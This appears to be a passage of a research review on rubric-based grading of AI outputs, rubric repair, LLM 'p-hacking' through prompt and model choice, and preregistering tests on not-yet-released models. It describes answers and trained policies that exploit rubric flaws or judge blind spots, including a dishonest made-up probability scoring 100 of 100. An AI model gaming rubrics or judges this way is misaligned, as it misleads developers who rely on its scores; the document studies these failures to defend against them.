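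In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris. An answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added a check on the city's location.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers where the better answer was already known. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the agents attacked the rubric without writing bad answers, and to 72.8% when they wrote answers that weren't meant to exploit it. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. All the agents used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the confirming and reviewing agents may have missed the same flaws as the attacking agent.

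*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposes a rule for accepting a new criterion. One agent writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it no longer does. Another agent writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits that answer to meet the criterion. The criterion enters the rubric only if the answer that meets it is better in both pairs. A criterion that required checking multiple-choice options "in at least two separate reasoning steps" failed the second comparison, because a strong one-step answer was just as good.

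The team also tested whether a model can spot a bad criterion by reading the rubric. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It chose correctly 40% of the time from the text alone and 91% of the time from answers written to fit each version. Developers who review changes to a rubric should therefore look at the answers the rubric rewards as well as its wording.

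### Faults that every answer shares

Committing to a rubric in advance doesn't help if its author has already given in to the question's demand for an unsupported conclusion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that demand a firm conclusion the evidence can't support. One requires an exact probability, without hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The supplied evidence includes no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer has to explain that nobody can derive the number.

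Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric in which one criterion gave full marks for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. Another model read the rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. The judge gave that answer 100 out of 100 and the honest answer 36.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models on 150 of these tasks. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. The failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, rubrics written from a list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed. This is partly by construction, because the verifier used the same list to identify dishonest answers. The rates also depend heavily on the verifier. With the same 45 rubrics and answers from one model, three versions of the verifier gave failure rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

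No one trained a policy on these rubrics, and the attacker had access to the criteria, which a policy normally doesn't. The benchmark also didn't test revised rubrics. But methods that compare current answers would probably work poorly on such tasks. If every answer gives a made-up probability, there is no honest answer to compare them with. Rezaei and colleagues also told their model not to add criteria from its own knowledge. Two made-up probabilities might differ only in how clearly the answers present them.

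### Amending a rubric and amending a study plan

CONSORT requires researchers who change a trial's outcomes to declare the change and explain it. A training system can meet the first requirement automatically by saving every version of the rubric. Reading that record is harder, since Tian and colleagues' best method made 3,336 updates across three runs, one for each type of video. Limits on each change and an outside measure that can detect bad changes therefore matter more than the record.

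| Method | Who proposes a change | What they have seen | What limits the change | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | o3-mini | Current and earlier answers | Human criteria stay | Human criteria for new questions; public benchmarks |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Current answers and their searches | Initial criteria stay; new ones must separate answers | Four public benchmarks |
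| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Current answers and scores | Only criteria that every answer meets can change | Twelve fixed measures; Claude; human readers |
| Rubric Dropout | Nobody | Nothing | A random draw | A stronger judge on new questions |
| *Rubric Armor* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Bad answers it wrote itself | The bad answer must lose marks; a reviewer must agree | Known preferences; trained policies |

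By this comparison, revising rubrics during training restores some of the judge's freedom, since a model that has seen the answers decides what counts. That model has less freedom than an unconstrained judge, because the new criteria apply to all the answers in a group and the limits on changes are fixed. The policy could still influence the criteria through what it writes. None of these teams tested for this influence by planting a feature designed to win favourable criteria, similar to the bonus that Wang and colleagues planted in the judge.

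All three teams that revised rubrics during training tested the results against an evaluation that stayed fixed. Rezaei and colleagues came closest to reporting the original analysis beside the amended one, because their test used only human-written criteria, none of which came from the revision process. But the same model graded the answers in training and in that test, so it could have repeated its mistakes. Their comparisons judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro avoid that problem, as do their multiple-choice questions.

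An evaluation can stay fixed even if nobody committed to it beforehand. These papers don't describe a public plan, made before training, that named the tests and comparisons. Tian and colleagues chose their best method by its score on the same test they used to report the gain. This probably overstates the gain slightly, although all their other versions beat fixed rubrics too. Nobody has compared revision with dropout, or with a rubric repaired before training, in the same long training run.

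## Committing to tests on models not yet released

Naming a final test in advance doesn't settle how to run it. Someone who evaluates an AI model, or uses one to label data, still chooses the model, the prompt wording, the answer format and the decoding settings, which control how random the model's output is. Any of these choices can change the result, and trying an alternative takes minutes.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much a researcher could gain from these choices. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 models and several versions of each prompt, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. By picking the right model and prompt, a researcher could have got a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and could have hidden 98.1% of the true effects. Honest researchers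 were also at risk, because a reasonable model and prompt chosen at random led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, even with the best models tested. Missed effects were more common than false positives.

Ordinary preregistration does little to stop a deliberate search of this kind, because it relies on the data not existing yet. A psychologist can't privately find out how 200 students will behave next month, but a researcher using a language model can run the whole study, keep the prompt that works, register it and run it again. Although the researcher already knew the results when registering the plan, the registration date will still precede the official run, and the result will usually repeat because the model and prompt are the same.

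### Experiments that cost a dollar

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices that researchers gain when their participants are AI agents instead of people.

| Stage | Choices a researcher could make after seeing results |
|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | Company, model version, decoding settings, how much reasoning to allow |
| Setting up its environment | Memory, tools, number of agents and their roles |
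| Writing the prompt | Wording, order of instructions, worked examples, background documents |
| Designing the experiment | Tasks, scenarios, number of answers per condition |
| Processing the answers | How to read an unclear answer; whether to retry, drop or count a refusal |

Researchers also have to make the familiar choices about analysis and reporting. As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, a bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible estimate, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Some of that spread may be real, since a model could be biased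 on one question and not on another. But a researcher who reported only a few versions could have concluded that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the number.

Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers register the exact prompts, model versions and rules for refusals. Researchers who plan to test several models or prompts have to list them all and report every result.

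Vaccaro also answers an objection from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023). The paper argues that preregistration works for ordinary experiments because their high cost already discourages researchers from trying many versions, but that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions. Reviews of existing studies are also cheap to redo, and medical researchers still register them because they could otherwise choose which studies to include after seeing the results.

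The disagreement partly depends on what the experiment is for. Horton and colleagues treat simulations of people as closer to economic theory than to evidence, and expect researchers to confirm the findings with real people. A false positive then wastes some follow-up work. The error matters much more when the AI system is the subject, as in a safety evaluation, because there may be no later experiment to correct it.

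Vaccaro's reply doesn't solve the problem of private trial runs, however. The template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering, but a researcher who wanted to hide those trials could leave them out.

### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make the private trial run less useful. Researchers develop their method on existing models, then register it along with criteria for which future models will be eligible. They run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after that. They can't have tuned the prompt on that model because they had no access to it.

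The description has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or researchers could decide that an inconvenient model doesn't count. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known results. In one, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so they assumed the true share of AI reviews was zero and counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, a model compared 100 people's food diaries from two consecutive days, as if a researcher wanted to show that a diet programme had reduced how much people ate on the second day. There was no programme, and the second day was lower in calories about half the time. A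 hack succeeded if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on each task. Six used different prompts, including a plain one, one with worked examples, and one that called the approach promising and gave rules for unclear cases. Two kept the plain prompt but changed the decoding settings, and three put ten items into a single prompt. They ran all 11 configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They then registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and tested six models released between 31 March and 27 May. At least one hack worked on 12 of the 14 existing models and on four of the six new ones.

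| All 20 models | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Models with usable answers on which at least one hack worked | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Usable combinations of model and configuration that worked | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Successful hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

A researcher who could try all 11 configurations would therefore have succeeded on most models, but one who had committed to a hack that worked on one model would have seen it fail on the next nearly three-quarters of the time.

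The first model eligible for the preregistered test was xAI's Grok 4.20. Only one of the seven hacks that had worked on the model before it, GPT-5.4, worked again. Thomas and colleagues disclose that their registration hadn't listed GPT-5.4 among the existing models, but this makes little difference, because none of the five hacks that had worked on the next most recent model, GPT-5.3, worked on Grok 4.20.

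Using a newer model without committing to anything in advance would not have given the same protection. Five hacks worked on Grok 4.20, so a researcher who waited for it could still have found one.

Many of the 44 hacks for food diaries were probably luck. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Statistical significance requires 59%, which only two of the hacks reached, and neither reached it on the next model. The hacks were also hardly more likely than other configurations to work on the next model. The diaries therefore show that a fresh run removes lucky results, but a fresh sample of diaries might have removed them just as well.

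The peer reviews are a better test of whether real biases carry over. A hack that worked on one model also worked on the next 26% of the time, about twice the rate for all configurations. Some of these hacks seem to have exploited a tendency that several models share, although six cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The protocol gives up little ability to detect real effects and adds only a short delay. In the diary task, Thomas and colleagues created real effects by resampling the data, and tests on the next model detected them about as often as a second run on the same model did. Someone registering on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next release.

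### Hacks that survive

As with any preregistration, a researcher could secretly register several versions and report only the one that works. If each has a 27% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five survives is

$$1 - 0.73^5 \approx 79\%.$$

Thomas and colleagues point out that registries can reduce this risk by blocking near-duplicates and eventually making every plan public.

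A researcher could also register the hack most likely to work on a new model. Thomas and colleagues tried choosing the configuration with the largest effect on the latest model, and the one that had worked on the most models so far. Hacks chosen either way still failed at least 60% of the time. When they considered each company's models separately, hacks failed at least half the time, but some of these groups were very small.

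The hardest loophole to close is a bias that successive models share, because a new model repeats the error even if nobody tuned a prompt on it. Four of the six surviving hacks on the peer reviews put ten reviews into one prompt. This format worked first on Gemini 3 Flash, then on Claude Opus 4.6 and then Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled up to 13% of the reviews as AI.

Other evidence suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. If accurate models continue to share errors this way, waiting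 for the next model may offer less protection as models improve.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The models' confidence may not reveal these shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though this rests on only 46 questions.

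### Comparing the paper with the plan

Even with the best protocol, someone has to check that the researchers followed it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The paper presents a free tool, also called RegCheck, that uses language models to make comparing a paper with its registration faster.

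A user gives RegCheck the registration and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software finds the most relevant passages in both documents, and a language model then reports a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. RegCheck is in effect an AI judge with criteria fixed in advance. It normally judges each criterion in a separate request, so that a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't affect its verdict on the statistics, and it shows the quotations each verdict is based on.

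In an invented example, a diabetes trial planned to exclude patients whose kidney function was below 30, but the paper reported a limit of 45. RegCheck would flag the change, which a tired reviewer could easily miss, and an expert would decide whether it matters.

Nobody yet knows how accurate RegCheck is. Cummins and colleagues say it seemed generally very accurate in their informal testing and sometimes caught deviations they had missed. They offer no guarantee, however, and advise users to check every verdict. They plan to test whether it agrees with human reviewers as closely as the reviewers agree with one another, and whether it finds errors planted in artificial papers.

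Ying, Ninan, Cummins and colleagues (2026) tested a related system in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*. The system used language models to compare early and late registry entries for 150 medical trials. It found 96.1% of the outcomes that investigators had dropped and 97.9% of those they had added. It also detected 97% of the changes to outcomes that appeared in both entries, and 95% of the changes it reported were real.

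That last figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because 84% of those outcomes had changed, often just by gaining detail. The published rates imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the outcomes that hadn't changed. It also compared one registry entry with another, which is easier than finding the same information in a paper. Still, it cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, and a person needed about 27 minutes to check its output, while Goldacre's team spent hours on each trial.

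Models may also check research that other models have done. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies under a human author's direction, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the reports. Claude preregistered nearly all of the studies before making any requests to the models under study. The paper acknowledges that, under this arrangement, any defect that looks right to a language model can go unnoticed.

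### A final judge for a trained model

Developers who train a model with a rubric could use the same idea by committing to a final check with a judge model that hasn't been released yet. A reference panel is useful, but if its models are already available, a developer can keep adjusting the rubric or choosing between training runs until the model scores well with the panel. A judge released later can't influence those decisions.

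Suppose a developer has frozen a medical rubric and finished training. Before the final check, the developer registers a plan to compare a specific trained model with the untrained one on 500 questions that doctors have yet to write. The judge will be the first model that another company releases after the plan is registered, provided it reaches a set score on questions with known answers. The plan also includes the judge's instructions, the share of comparisons the trained model must win, and a promise to publish the result. The instructions need to be in the plan because they can decide the outcome, as they did in Ryu and colleagues' experiments.

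The new judge should compare the answers without seeing the rubric, because a judge that applies the rubric can't show what it leaves out. If the developer changes the rubric in response to the result, testing the new version will require a newer judge and new questions. The wait may be longer than ten days, because that figure includes releases from four companies.

This check would catch a policy that had learned to exploit one judge's peculiarities, but it could miss one that exploits errors most judges make. GPT-4.1 missed this kind of exploitation in Liu and colleagues' policy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one removes some of this inflation, unless training has taught the model to make more of the mistakes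 the judge shares. The developer should therefore also commit to a test that doesn't rely on an AI judge, such as new questions with answers that a program can check, or a comparison by doctors who have never seen the rubric.
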